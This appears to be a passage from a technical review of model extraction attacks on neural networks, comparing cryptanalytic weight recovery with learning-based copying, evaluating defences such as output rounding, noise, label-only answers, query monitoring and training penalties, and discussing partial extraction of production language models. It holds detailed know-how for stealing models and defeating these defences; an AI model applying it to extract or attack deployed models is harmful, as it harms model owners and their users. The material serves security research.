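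A fast algorithm for deciding whether any two networks are equivalent could also be used to solve subset-sum problems quickly. Subset sum is NP-hard, and a list of 100 numbers has about 10³⁰ subsets.

Both proofs show only that some networks are hard to steal, so neither rules out attacks on ordinary trained networks. Gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce errors on the training examples, so it is unlikely to build a precise box in a region that contains none of them. An efficient attack still has to assume that the victim has no such hidden regions. A random search did find the neurons in the one-layer networks that Jagielski and colleagues trained.

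Persistent neurons cause a related problem in deep trained networks. Ito and colleagues studied them with label-only access, but to measure a neuron's signature directly, an attacker who sees logits also needs an input where that neuron switches.

The NP-hardness result means that a copy may be correct even if nobody can verify it on every input. To check copies of small networks, Carlini and colleagues used a solver that represents each ReLU by a yes-or-no variable. In the worst case, the solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Testing a copy on a billion sampled inputs took less than an hour per network.

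### Computing time

Carlini and colleagues extracted the network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, so their program made more than 800 queries a second. An attacker who sent the same queries one at a time to a service that took a tenth of a second to answer each would wait about 82 hours for the answers.

As layers get wider, computing time can grow faster than the number of queries. Foerster and colleagues compared second layers of 64 and 128 neurons in networks trained on random data. The wider layer had four times as many parameters and took 4.6 times as many queries, but recovering its signatures took 5.6 times as long (759 seconds instead of 135). The program has to sort a growing collection of partial signatures into groups. Discarding signatures that added no new information made the attack on a 128-neuron layer 1.3 times faster and reduced its queries by a factor of 1.2.

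Refining the weights can take longer still. On a small MNIST network, Foerster and colleagues spent about 23 seconds per neuron on this step, 33 times as long as on recovering the signatures.

Later attacks are often described as running in polynomial time, but they can still be slow. For the neuron wiggle, the work for one layer is proportional to *snd*³, where *s* is the number of critical points per neuron, *n* is the layer's width and *d* is the larger of *n* and the number of inputs. Doubling both the width and the number of inputs multiplies the work by 16.

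*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) also claims that a polynomial number of queries and polynomial computing time are enough to extract networks that multiply negative values by a learned factor instead of setting them to zero. The claim covers target models that return raw outputs and those that return only their highest scores. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, polynomial-time attacks remain limited to relatively small or simple networks.

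An attacker who doesn't know the layer widths has more work to do. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts by guessing one neuron for each hidden layer and raises the guess one neuron at a time. For each guess, the attack runs part of the weight recovery and checks whether the results fit. A layer of 128 neurons therefore takes at least 128 partial runs.

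In their later paper, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), Ito and colleagues recovered the signatures of small networks from labels alone in 25 seconds to 66 minutes, not counting the time spent collecting intersection points.

A learning-based attack avoids these searches, but the attacker has to train the copy. Training time depends on the copy's architecture and the number of training images, not directly on the victim's depth. Training a large network can be expensive. Jagielski and colleagues cite a hardware cost of $61,000 for one training run of a Google model with 340 million parameters, and an attacker who tries several architectures or settings pays for several runs. Jagielski and colleagues don't give training times for their ImageNet copies, so their results don't allow a direct comparison in hours.

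## What each attack requires of the victim, and how defences affect it

Even an attacker with unlimited queries and time will fail if the victim doesn't fit the attack's assumptions. The table compares the assumptions behind the weight calculation that Carlini and colleagues published in 2020 with those of a learning-based attack:

| | Calculating the weights (2020) | Training a copy |
|---|---|---|
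| Architecture | The attacker knows the number and width of the layers | The copy must be large enough for the task |
| Type of layer | Fully connected | Any |
| Activation function | ReLU | Any |
| Inputs | Any real numbers the attacker chooses | Images like the victim's, or a way to generate useful ones |
| Arithmetic | 64-bit | Any precision good enough for normal use |
| Answers | Logits | Labels, though probabilities work better |

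Many image classifiers don't meet the requirements in the middle column. Their owners rarely reveal the architecture, most of the classifiers have convolutional layers, and graphics processors commonly run them with 16-bit numbers. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels. The smallest possible change is about 0.004 of the brightness range, so the attacker can't take steps of a millionth of that range.

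These details matter much less to a learning-based attack, which uses the victim only as a source of labels. But the size of the copy does matter. For example, a copy with one hidden neuron has only one fold, so training cannot make it match a victim with two folds.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers removed several of the assumptions in the middle column, mostly one or two at a time and on small networks.

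### Working out the architecture

In the 2020 attack, the attacker groups the measured signatures by neuron. The largest groups usually belong to the current layer, so if that layer has 64 neurons, the attacker keeps the 64 largest groups and discards the rest, which come from deeper layers. An attacker who doesn't know the layer's width doesn't know how many groups to keep.

Shen and colleagues raise their guess for the width one neuron at a time and check each guess with two tests. The first test uses the next layer's recovered weights. Suppose the attacker guesses that the first layer has three neurons in the earlier network, where R = ReLU(P + 2Q − 4). The third signature then belongs to no neuron in that layer. R doesn't depend on it, so R's recovered weights are (1, 2, 0). The number of zeros at the end equals the number of surplus neurons.

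The second test uses sign recovery. In the two-neuron example with output 3P + Q, a step that changes P and leaves Q alone changes the output when taken in one direction but not in the other, but an attacker who has missed Q can't hold it fixed. From (1, 1), a step of 0.5 along x₁ changes the output from 2 to 5.5, and the opposite step changes it to 1.5. Neither step leaves the output at 2, so the guess is too low.

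A separate test identifies the last hidden layer, where each neuron has the same effect on the output at all its critical points. Shen and colleagues ran complete attacks on a range of fully connected ReLU networks, including some whose layers widen. The attacks still needed logits, but the results suggest that keeping the architecture secret gives such networks little protection.

### Convolution and pooling

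A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position, the kernel acts like a neuron whose weights are zero outside a small patch, so the attack on fully connected layers also works here. Max pooling complicates the attack. It keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the output can have a fold where two values in a window are equal, even though no ReLU switches there. The slope change at such a fold gives the difference between two neurons' weights, and an attacker who mistakes it for a signature gets the wrong weights.

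Attackers can also benefit from the shared kernel. They can combine measurements from different positions in the image, because all of them contain the same few weights. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* uses this to recover the convolutional layers of a max-pooling LeNet-5 from labels alone, and compares the result with two earlier attacks:

| Pooling | Answers | Convolutional layers recovered | Queries | Hours |
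|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Labels | Both | 2^30.96 (2.1 billion) | 12.7 |
| Max | Logits | Both | 2^27.29 (164 million) | 42.1 |
| Average | Labels | Second only | 2^32.34 (5.4 billion) | 190.8 |

The attack using labels took 13 times as many queries as the one using logits but less time. The times for the two earlier attacks come from their own papers, so differences in hardware and software may explain part of the difference in time. The two convolutional layers have only 2,550 weights between them. In a standard LeNet-5, most of the weights are in the fully connected layers, which this result doesn't cover.

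The pattern of zeros in the recovered weights also reveals the architecture. If a neuron's weights are nonzero only on a 5-by-5 patch, the kernel is 5 by 5, and the distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* that they recovered the convolutional architecture of every network they tested, with either logits or labels. For one network with two convolutional layers, the whole attack from logits took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes. About 17 seconds of that time was spent working out the architecture, which required no extra queries. Their most varied test network had three convolutional layers with one, two and three output channels, and labelled 89.3% of MNIST test images correctly. Such networks are far smaller than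 most modern image classifiers.

*Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends cryptanalytic extraction to recurrent networks, which process sequences such as time series one step at a time.

### When the activation function has no corner

Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that their attack and the 2020 one both need a ReLU-like activation function, because they rely on an abrupt change in the output at a critical point. A PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a learned factor, still has such a change. If P used a factor of 0.25, the slope change at (1, 1) would be 0.75 × (6, −3) = (4.5, −2.25), still a multiple of P's weights (2, −1). *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* extends the attack to PReLU networks.

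Smooth activation functions are a bigger change because they remove the corners that the attacker searches for. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, however short the attacker's step is. GELU, which is common in modern networks, multiplies a value *z* by the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Its slope is almost 0 for very negative values and almost 1 for large positive ones, but it changes gradually in between. Moving *z* from 0 to 0.000001 changes the slope by less than a millionth, so an attacker taking the tiny steps of the 2020 attack would measure almost no change.

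*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, CRYPTO 2026) replaces the corner with two other sources of information. The first is the pair of nearly linear zones on either side of the transition. If P and Q used GELU, P's value would be −5 at the input (10, 24) and 5 at (15, 24), while Q's would be above 30 at both. GELU's slope is within 0.00001 of 0 at −5 and of 1 at 5, so the network's gradient is almost exactly (1, 1) at the first input and (7, −2) at the second, and the difference is again (6, −3). The attacker has to take a longer step, but other neurons' contributions still cancel if those neurons stay in their linear zones.

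The second source is curvature, meaning the rate at which the slope changes. In P's transition zone, with Q far outside its own, the second derivatives of the output form a matrix proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of this matrix is a multiple of P's weights. An attacker can measure the matrix anywhere in the zone, not just at one exact point. This may help explain why Asselineau and colleagues find signatures easier to recover for several activation functions than for ReLU. But if many neurons are in transition at once, their matrices add up and the attacker has to separate them.

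Asselineau and colleagues cover GELU, SiLU, SELU, sigmoid and other functions that become nearly linear outside a narrow range. They also show that an attacker can work out which activation function the victim uses. A smooth or secret activation function is therefore not a reliable defence.

### Why low precision affects the two families differently

Suppose the victim with output 3P + Q rounds its answers to four decimal places. An attacker at the critical point (1, 1) steps in both directions along x₁ to measure the slope change, which should be 6:

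| Step | Exact outputs | Rounded outputs | Measured slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2.000007 and 1.999999 | 2.0000 and 2.0000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 and 1.9 | 2.7000 and 1.9000 | 6 |

Rounding removes the whole signal if the attacker uses the short step, but the long step gives the right answer as long as no other neuron switches within 0.1 of the critical point.

The same rounding has almost no effect on a learning-based attack. The logits 2, 1 and −1 still give the label "cat", and labels change only on the rare inputs where the top two logits are almost equal. Even much coarser rounding leaves useful training data. Rounded to one decimal place, the probabilities 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Training on these values would push the half-trained copy's cat logit up by 0.2 instead of 0.205, and its horse logit down by 0.2 instead of 0.165.

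A victim that calculates with 16-bit numbers rounds at every layer. If it rounded only the final output, the step of 0.1 would give a slope change of about 5.996, an error of about 0.07%. That may be good enough for one layer, but it would be a serious problem in a deeper network, because errors in one layer grow in the next. Rounding inside the network adds further errors, and the attacker can't always take longer steps, because the folds in a large network are close together.

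*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* claims that query attacks don't apply to its 16-bit networks, based on a judgement about published methods. Its experiments simulate a different attack, which works out weights from a device's power consumption. The simulated attacker gets a noise-free reading related to every intermediate sum. Even so, 150,000 readings were not enough to recover every weight exactly in an eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.45% accuracy. One reason is that two neighbouring values of a weight often produce the same result after rounding. An attacker who sees only the network's outputs has far less information and would presumably find exact recovery even harder.

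Approximate recovery was much easier. With about 5,000 readings, the simulated attack produced a copy as accurate as the victim. Low precision therefore protects better against recovery of the exact weights than against the creation of a useful copy.

### Rounding and noise as defences

In their 2020 paper, Carlini and colleagues said that an owner could easily break their attack by detecting it, adding noise to the outputs or returning only labels. This is still true of the published attack, but later researchers have adapted it to some of these defences.

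*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student course report from MIT by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tested rounding on very small networks. The original attack succeeded in eight of nine runs with unrounded outputs. Rounding outputs to multiples of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ made it fail in all nine, although this changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion on average.

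They then wrote an attack that uses the longest steps it can without crossing a fold. They counted a run as successful if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the victim's output:

| Outputs rounded to multiples of | Successes on 20-10-1 | Successes on 40-20-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
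| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

This standard of success is very loose, and many of these copies are far from functionally equivalent. The smallest errors, about 10⁻⁴ of the output, came with the finest rounding, and errors reached nearly a tenth of the output when it was rounded to multiples of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Rounding made the copies less accurate even when it didn't stop the attack.

Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding sacrifices some precision, because the owner has to round more coarsely to stop the adapted attack. In their measurements, though, rounding to multiples of 3 × 10⁻⁵ changed the outputs by only about five parts in a million on average, which hardly anyone using a classifier would notice. A bigger concern for the owner is that nobody has established how coarse the rounding must be to be safe. In a preliminary test on a 10-15-15-1 network, the adapted attack still produced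 a useful copy when the outputs were rounded to multiples of 0.008, which changes them by about 0.1% on average.

Longer steps also help the attack withstand noise. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) tests an attack on a GELU block that the attacker can query directly, and scores how well the recovered weight directions line up with the true ones. With the default step of 0.01, the score was 0.3255 when the block rounded its outputs to four decimals and 0.3295 when it added random noise of similar size. With a step of 0.3, the score under rounding rose to 0.9188, and about 87% of directions scored at least 0.90 under either defence, compared with none at the default step. The test used one small block, and the paper doesn't rule out that stronger rounding or noise could work.

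Instead of adding small noise, a service can sometimes give a deliberately wrong answer. *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models under encryption, cites a theorem on how little this achieves. If the server answers wrongly with probability ρ, and ρ is below one half, extraction takes at most

$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}$$

times as many queries, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. With ρ = 0.1, the fraction is 12.5. Honest users would get a wrong answer one time in ten, while the attacker would pay for perhaps a few dozen times as many queries.

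### Returning fewer scores, or only labels

Replacing logits with probabilities does not by itself prevent a weight calculation. For any two classes,

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = z_1 - z_2,$$

and the difference between two logits of a ReLU network is also piecewise linear. The probabilities 0.705 and 0.259 give 1.001, where the exact difference is 1. The error comes from rounding the probabilities to three decimals, so two scores with enough digits can still reveal folds.

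Returning fewer scores doesn't necessarily weaken a learning-based attack. In the ImageNet experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the copy was about as accurate when the victim returned only its top five probabilities as when it returned all 1,000.

Returning only the label is a much stronger restriction. Until 2024, researchers working on functionally equivalent extraction considered it a defence, because every attack of that kind needed raw outputs. Ito and colleagues have since extracted small trained networks from labels alone, but needed billions of queries.

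*HE-OFT* compares attacks that use logits with attacks that use labels on the same model, whose only secret part is a single linear layer. The attacker can compute the 768 features that enter this layer. With logits, 769 queries give enough linear equations to solve for the weights. With labels, the attacker has to search for the decision boundary, which takes 12,000 to 200,000 queries, or roughly 16 to 260 times as many.

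The effect of hiding the probabilities on a learning-based attack depends on the attacker's images. When Atli and colleagues tested an attack with unrelated images, hiding the probabilities made the copy much less accurate. Oliynyk and colleagues used images from the victim's own training collection and made an accurate copy from labels alone.

Returning only labels also withholds information from honest users. A clinic that sends uncertain scans to a specialist, for example, needs to know whether the classifier's confidence is 51% or 99%.

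### Monitoring and limiting queries

*HE-OFT* describes three defences that examine each query. A service can check whether a customer's queries look like a systematic sweep of the input space. It can give misleading answers to inputs that don't resemble its normal traffic. Or it can require a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before each answer, with harder puzzles for suspicious queries. None of these defences works if customers encrypt their inputs and the server computes on the encrypted data, because the server can't read the queries.

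Cryptanalytic attacks are easier to detect with this kind of monitoring. In their published form, they use long series of nearly identical inputs, many of which look nothing like photographs. Data-free extraction also uses unnatural images. A learning-based attack that uses photographs from the victim's field is harder to detect, because its inputs resemble those of other customers.

A query limit separates the two families even more clearly. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* considers access control particularly effective against attacks that need a very large number of queries, and recommends combining it with other defences. A limit of one million queries would stop Ito and colleagues' label-based attack but not the ImageNet attack, which needed far fewer.

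These defences also affect honest customers. Someone who submits unusual but genuine images may get misleading answers, and puzzles slow everyone down. A hospital or a large website may also need more than a million answers.

### Training a network to resist weight recovery

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed the first defence designed specifically against cryptanalytic attacks. It changes how the owner trains the network. The owner adds a penalty to the usual training loss,

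$$\lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \|w_i - w_j\|^2,$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the incoming weights of chosen pairs of neurons in a layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then makes these neurons' weights more similar. Kurian and Aysu reasoned that similar neurons would switch together, so the attacker would measure a mixture of their weights. Since the attack works layer by layer, they argued that protecting the first layer could protect the rest.

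The defence has little effect on honest users, since accuracy changed by less than 1% and the trained network runs as fast as before. The attacks extracted unprotected networks in between 14 minutes and four hours, but could not extract the protected ones within 48 hours.

However, this reasoning fails when neurons are identical. Suppose two neurons have the same weights *w* and the same bias, and outgoing weights of 3 and 1. They always switch together, and the slope change is 3*w* + 1*w* = 4*w*. This is still a multiple of the right weights, and a single neuron with an outgoing weight of 4 can replace both. Making neurons identical therefore helps the attacker. The defence can work only if the neurons are similar but not identical, and if the attacker can't tell them apart.

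In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues found that similar neurons rarely switch together within the short steps the attack uses. They tested six protected MNIST networks with first layers of 8 to 64 neurons. With a step of 10⁻⁴, only 15 of 301,632 measurements in one network crossed more than one neuron's boundary, and none did in the other five.

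The original attack had failed at a later stage, when it grouped signatures by neuron. For a layer with 784 inputs, it assigned two signatures to the same neuron if as few as ten of the 784 weights matched after scaling. In the protected network with 64 neurons, this rule produced 50,074 false matches and joined all 64 neurons into one group. It produced no false matches in unprotected networks.

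Wu and colleagues changed the rule to compare all the weights measured in both signatures. For example, a rule that needs three matching weights would join two neurons with weights (2, 4, −2, 6) and (2, 4, −2, 1). The new rule finds the scale factor that brings the second vector closest to the first, here 1.2. The remaining difference is 63% of the first vector's length, so the rule keeps the neurons separate. It also requires the biases to match under the same scale factor, which separates neurons with parallel boundaries.

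With this change, the attack recovered every first-layer signature in all six protected networks, up from none, with a largest relative error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Wu and colleagues did not extract the complete networks, so the defence may still hinder later steps. Foerster and colleagues had found that signs are hardest to recover for neurons with similar weights, and Kurian and Aysu had designed the penalty partly to create more such neurons.

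The penalty gives no obvious protection against a learning-based attack. The protected network's outputs are almost as accurate as an ordinary network's, so they remain useful for training a copy.

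## What each kind of copy can be used for

Jagielski and Papernot distinguish two motives for copying a model. A thief wants a working model to use or sell, and so needs accuracy. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants to study the victim, usually to prepare another attack on it, and so needs fidelity.

| Aim | Motive | What the copy must get right | Approach that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a competing service | Theft | The correct labels | Learning-based, even for large image classifiers |
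| Making adversarial examples | Reconnaissance | The victim's labels on slightly altered inputs | Learning-based with mixed success; cryptanalytic on small networks |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Reconnaissance | The victim's confidence | Learning-based |
| Inspecting internal representations | Reconnaissance | The weights | Cryptanalytic, on small networks only |

### A competing service

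A thief who sells labels from a copied model gains nothing by reproducing the victim model's mistakes. A customer who pays for a label on a photograph of a cat wants "cat", even if the victim model would have labeled it "dog".

In the ImageNet attack by Jagielski and colleagues, the most accurate copy had 96.24% top-5 agreement with the victim. A network with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet's own labels and none of the victim's answers, had 95.11%. Most of the agreement therefore came from both networks being right. Oliynyk and colleagues compared two victims with the same architecture and found that the more accurate one led to copies with higher fidelity, because a victim that makes fewer mistakes is easier to copy.

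*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* questions whether a high-fidelity copy is as useful in practice as the original. One of the models the researchers copied predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They made 5,000 variants of the copy at each of several settings by randomly switching off a small share of its neurons. Even when that share was at most 3%, they found variants that gave 8% to 10% of people a conflicting prediction. Measures of fairness between racial groups also varied.

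In the paper, between 20% and 74% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one of 5,000 variants. Percentages this high are easy to reach with so many variants, because even if each differed on only 0.1% of people, the average person would get five conflicting predictions. The differences don't stop a copy from competing on accuracy, but they matter to the people affected and to a thief who has promised customers the same decisions as the original service.

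### Making adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. To choose the change, an attacker can use a copy to estimate the victim's slope, which is how its output changes as the input changes. If the altered input also misleads the victim, it has transferred.

Whether an attack built on a copy transfers to the victim depends on how well the copy's slopes match the victim's and on how large a change the attacker may make. The two-neuron victim outputs "yes" when 3P + Q is greater than 2. At (0.7, 0.2) the sum is 1.5, so the output is "no", and the slope is (7, −2). An attacker who may change each input by 0.06 should raise x₁ and lower x₂, which brings the sum to 2.04 and changes the output. A copy that has missed P has slope (1, 1), so an attacker relying on it would raise both inputs. That brings the victim's sum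 to only 1.8, and the attack fails. With a change of 0.12 per input, raising both brings the sum to 2.1 and the attack succeeds.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used a trained copy, which they called a substitute, to attack victims that returned only labels. They started with about a hundred images of handwritten digits and trained a first copy on the victim's labels. They then shifted every image slightly along the copy's slope, where its answer was changing fastest, and sent the new images to the victim. Each round doubled the collection, so 100 images became 6,400 after six rounds. With the finished copy $\hat f$, they altered each test image $x$ with correct label $y$ in a single step:

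$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\hat f(x), y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the copy's loss, and every pixel changes by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε at 0.3 of the brightness range, a classifier hosted by the online service MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the altered images, although the copy had labelled only 81.20% of ordinary digits correctly. When the researchers began training a copy with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, its accuracy was 67.00%, but 78.72% of the altered images still misled the MetaMind classifier. Images altered using simpler copies made with 800 queries misled an Amazon model 96.19% of the time and a Google model 88.94% of the time.

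These results showed that an attacker could mislead a remote classifier without knowing its weights or training data. But Papernot and colleagues had trained all three victim models themselves by uploading digits to their own accounts. The Amazon model was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layer. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for training models on customers' own data, whereas Google had trained Google Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data.

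Jagielski and colleagues later reported 100% transfer from the calculated copies that they had repaired by training. The two sets of results differ in almost every condition:

| | Papernot and colleagues | Jagielski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Digit classifiers on three commercial services | Digit classifiers with one hidden layer |
| Answers | Labels | 64-bit logits |
| Queries | 800 for the Amazon and Google figures | 600,000 to 4.8 million |
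| Largest change to a pixel | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Steps used to alter an image | 1 | 20 |
| Transfer | 84% to 96% | 100% |

A change of 0.3 makes the attack easier, but using only a single step makes it weaker. Neither paper tested a trained copy and a calculated copy on the same victim, so the gap doesn't show how much the calculated weights improved transfer. An input that misleads an almost exact copy will nearly always mislead the original, so high transfer is expected. The largest recovered network reached 100% transfer even though it agreed with its victim on 99.31% of test images rather than all of them.

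### How much fidelity helps transfer

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* describes a high-fidelity copy as highly valuable for later adversarial attacks. Papernot and colleagues had earlier found no strong correlation between a copy's accuracy and how often adversarial examples made on it also fool the victim. They based this on copies of a traffic-sign classifier, where examples from the least accurate copy transferred at least as well as those from the others. But in their own test of nine architectures against one digit classifier, the correlation was about 0.88, and still 0.81 without the copy that had the victim's architecture (calculated from their published figures).

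Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, measured fidelity and transfer on the same copies. Their attacks used label-only access, a budget of 102,400 queries and copies with the same architecture as the victim. The table compares Papernot and colleagues' way of choosing queries with one that moves images towards other classes chosen at random. Targeted transfer counts an example only if the victim gives it the wrong label the attacker chose.

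| Victim's images | Choice of queries | Agreement on test images | Transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Papernot and colleagues' | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| MNIST | Towards other classes | 98.4% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Papernot and colleagues' | 77.5% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Towards other classes | 80.7% | 85.5% | 53.7% |

For each victim, the copy with higher agreement also transferred better. On MNIST, its agreement was 2.3 points higher and its targeted transfer was more than four times as high, probably because the second set of queries contained information about which class lay beyond each boundary. This pattern does not hold between victims, since the Fashion-MNIST copies agreed with their victim far less often than the MNIST copies did but transferred better. It also does not hold for two other ways of choosing queries on MNIST, as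 one gave 87.0% agreement and 12.0% transfer, while the other gave 83.4% agreement and 25.2% transfer.

The same paper's spiking networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses, randomly convert each image into pulses, so the same image can get different labels. When the attacker sent every MNIST image five times and kept the most frequent label, targeted transfer rose from 1.9% to 12.0%, but agreement stayed at about 90%. Agreement on ordinary test images therefore does not fully predict transfer. An attacker who wants adversarial examples needs a copy that matches the original on slightly altered images, close to where the label changes.

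*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) notes that many papers on substitute models report how well adversarial examples transfer to the victim, but not how well the copy does the victim's task. It also describes attacks that need no copy because they estimate the victim's gradient directly from queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples carry over between models as different as neural networks and decision trees, so the copy doesn't have to be the same kind of model as the victim.

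### Finding out what was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a record, such as one patient's scan, was in a model's training data. Models often fit their training records more closely than new ones, so unusually high confidence in the right answer suggests that the record was in the training data. Jagielski and colleagues argued in 2020 that a copy would help with this attack if it closely reproduced the victim model's confidence, but they did not test this.

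In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether a distilled network reveals which records were in the training data of the network it was distilled from. They trained a teacher network on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images and a student network on the teacher's probabilities for 14,725 other images. To test a record, they trained many more networks, half of them with that record in the teacher's training data, and checked which half the student resembled more. The average success rate was lower on the student than on the teacher, but for many records the test worked nearly as well, even though those records were not in the student's training data.

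The teacher's answers to other images can reveal whether a particular image was in its training data. The researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on one photograph of a red parrot by using its answers to ten other photographs. Only two of the ten showed birds. The other eight had similar red colours, and the teacher rated them as slightly bird-like if it had trained on the parrot.

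Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues apply the result to learning-based extraction, where the copy is the student. It probably applies most to attackers whose images resemble the victim's, because the risk was higher when the student's and teacher's images were similar. A similar test might also help the owner link logged queries to a suspected copy.

*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) used a copy to infer whether the victim had trained on a particular record, relying only on the victim's predicted labels. The attacker trains the copy on data from the same distribution as the victim's training data, then calculates the copy's loss on the record. A low loss suggests that the victim trained on that record.

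An attacker doesn't need a copy to test whether a record was in the victim's training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes an attack that queries the victim directly with altered versions of the record. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues point out that a student model can't leak more about the teacher's training data than the teacher does. The main advantage of a copy is that the attacker can query it as often as they like without the owner noticing.

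Calculating the weights may add little to a membership inference attack. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), attacks that see only a model's outputs are nearly as effective as those that also see its weights, because the best strategy relies mainly on the loss, which the attacker can calculate from the outputs. If the weights were calculated from labels alone, the copy can match every label and still give the wrong confidence, because labels don't determine the scale of the logits.

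### Inspecting internal representations

A network may learn more than its task requires. One trained to estimate age from photographs might also encode whether a person wears glasses, and someone who could read its hidden values might be able to recover that information. Jagielski and colleagues give this kind of inspection as a reason to want a functionally equivalent copy, but they did not test it on the networks they recovered.

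A trained copy is poor evidence about the victim's internals because it develops its own during training. It may encode a feature, such as glasses, that the victim does not. A calculated copy is much better evidence. Its neurons may be in a different order and on a different scale, but these differences don't remove information from the hidden values.

Functional equivalence alone doesn't quite guarantee this, because for some networks the copy's internals can differ from the victim's in more than order and scale.

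### When an exact copy is not the best one

A functionally equivalent copy has the same accuracy, mistakes and confidence as the victim model, so in principle it can serve all four aims if its internals also match. A thief may still prefer a smaller model, which costs less to run, or a more accurate one, which is easier to sell. An exact copy also reproduces any watermark, a pattern planted in the victim model's answers so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy.

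A copy can be smaller than the original model and still match it exactly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes large forests of decision trees that an attacker can copy with perfect fidelity as a single, more compact tree, because the trees in the forest overlap. A neural network with duplicate or dead neurons can be made smaller in a similar way. A thief who has an exact copy can compress it further by distilling it, without sending the victim another query. An exact copy is therefore a good starting point for a thief, but getting one takes more effort than necessary if the thief only needs correct labels.

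Papernot and colleagues found a case where an inexact copy was better than an exact one, even for reconnaissance. They trained a digit classifier to resist adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.15. One-step examples with a change of 0.4 fooled it 43.29% of the time when they were made with its own slopes, which an exact copy would reveal, and 71.25% of the time when they were made with the slopes of a trained copy. The training had made the victim's slopes near ordinary images less useful for finding its mistakes, but the copy's slopes didn't have this flaw. When the training used changes of 0.3, the victim's own slopes worked better again, fooling it 29.56% of the time, compared with 10.30% for the copy's. An attacker with an exact copy could avoid the problem by training a second copy on the labels the exact copy produces.

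## The two approaches applied to large language models

A large language model works like a classifier with a very long list of classes. It takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The service picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Both kinds of attack can therefore use the model's answers, but their results have differed greatly. Researchers have calculated one layer of such models, while laboratories accuse competitors of training on millions of answers from the laboratories' models.

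### Why nobody has calculated all the weights

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) explains why the attacks on ReLU networks don't carry over to language models. One obstacle is that measuring a slope requires changing the input by a tiny amount, but an attacker using the model as a customer can only replace one token with another. Replacing "cat" with "dog" swaps one long list of numbers inside the model for a different list, and the attacker can't send anything in between.

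The transformer architecture of most language models is another obstacle. Transformers alternate attention layers with feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block resembles the hidden layers in earlier sections, though it usually has a smooth activation function. An attention layer replaces each token's numbers with a weighted average over several tokens, and calculates the weights of this average from the same numbers. The output therefore doesn't change in proportion to the input, even over a short distance, and the flat pieces and folds that the attacker looks for disappear. Transformers also rescale the numbers between layers and add each block's input to its output.

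Large language models are harder to steal because of their size. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 transformer layers. Extracting it would take 2.1 trillion queries at the 12 queries per parameter that Jagielski and colleagues needed for one hidden layer. Foerster and colleagues' attack failed at the eighth layer of a network with only 16 neurons per layer. Language-model services also make extraction harder by returning rounded numbers, or only text.

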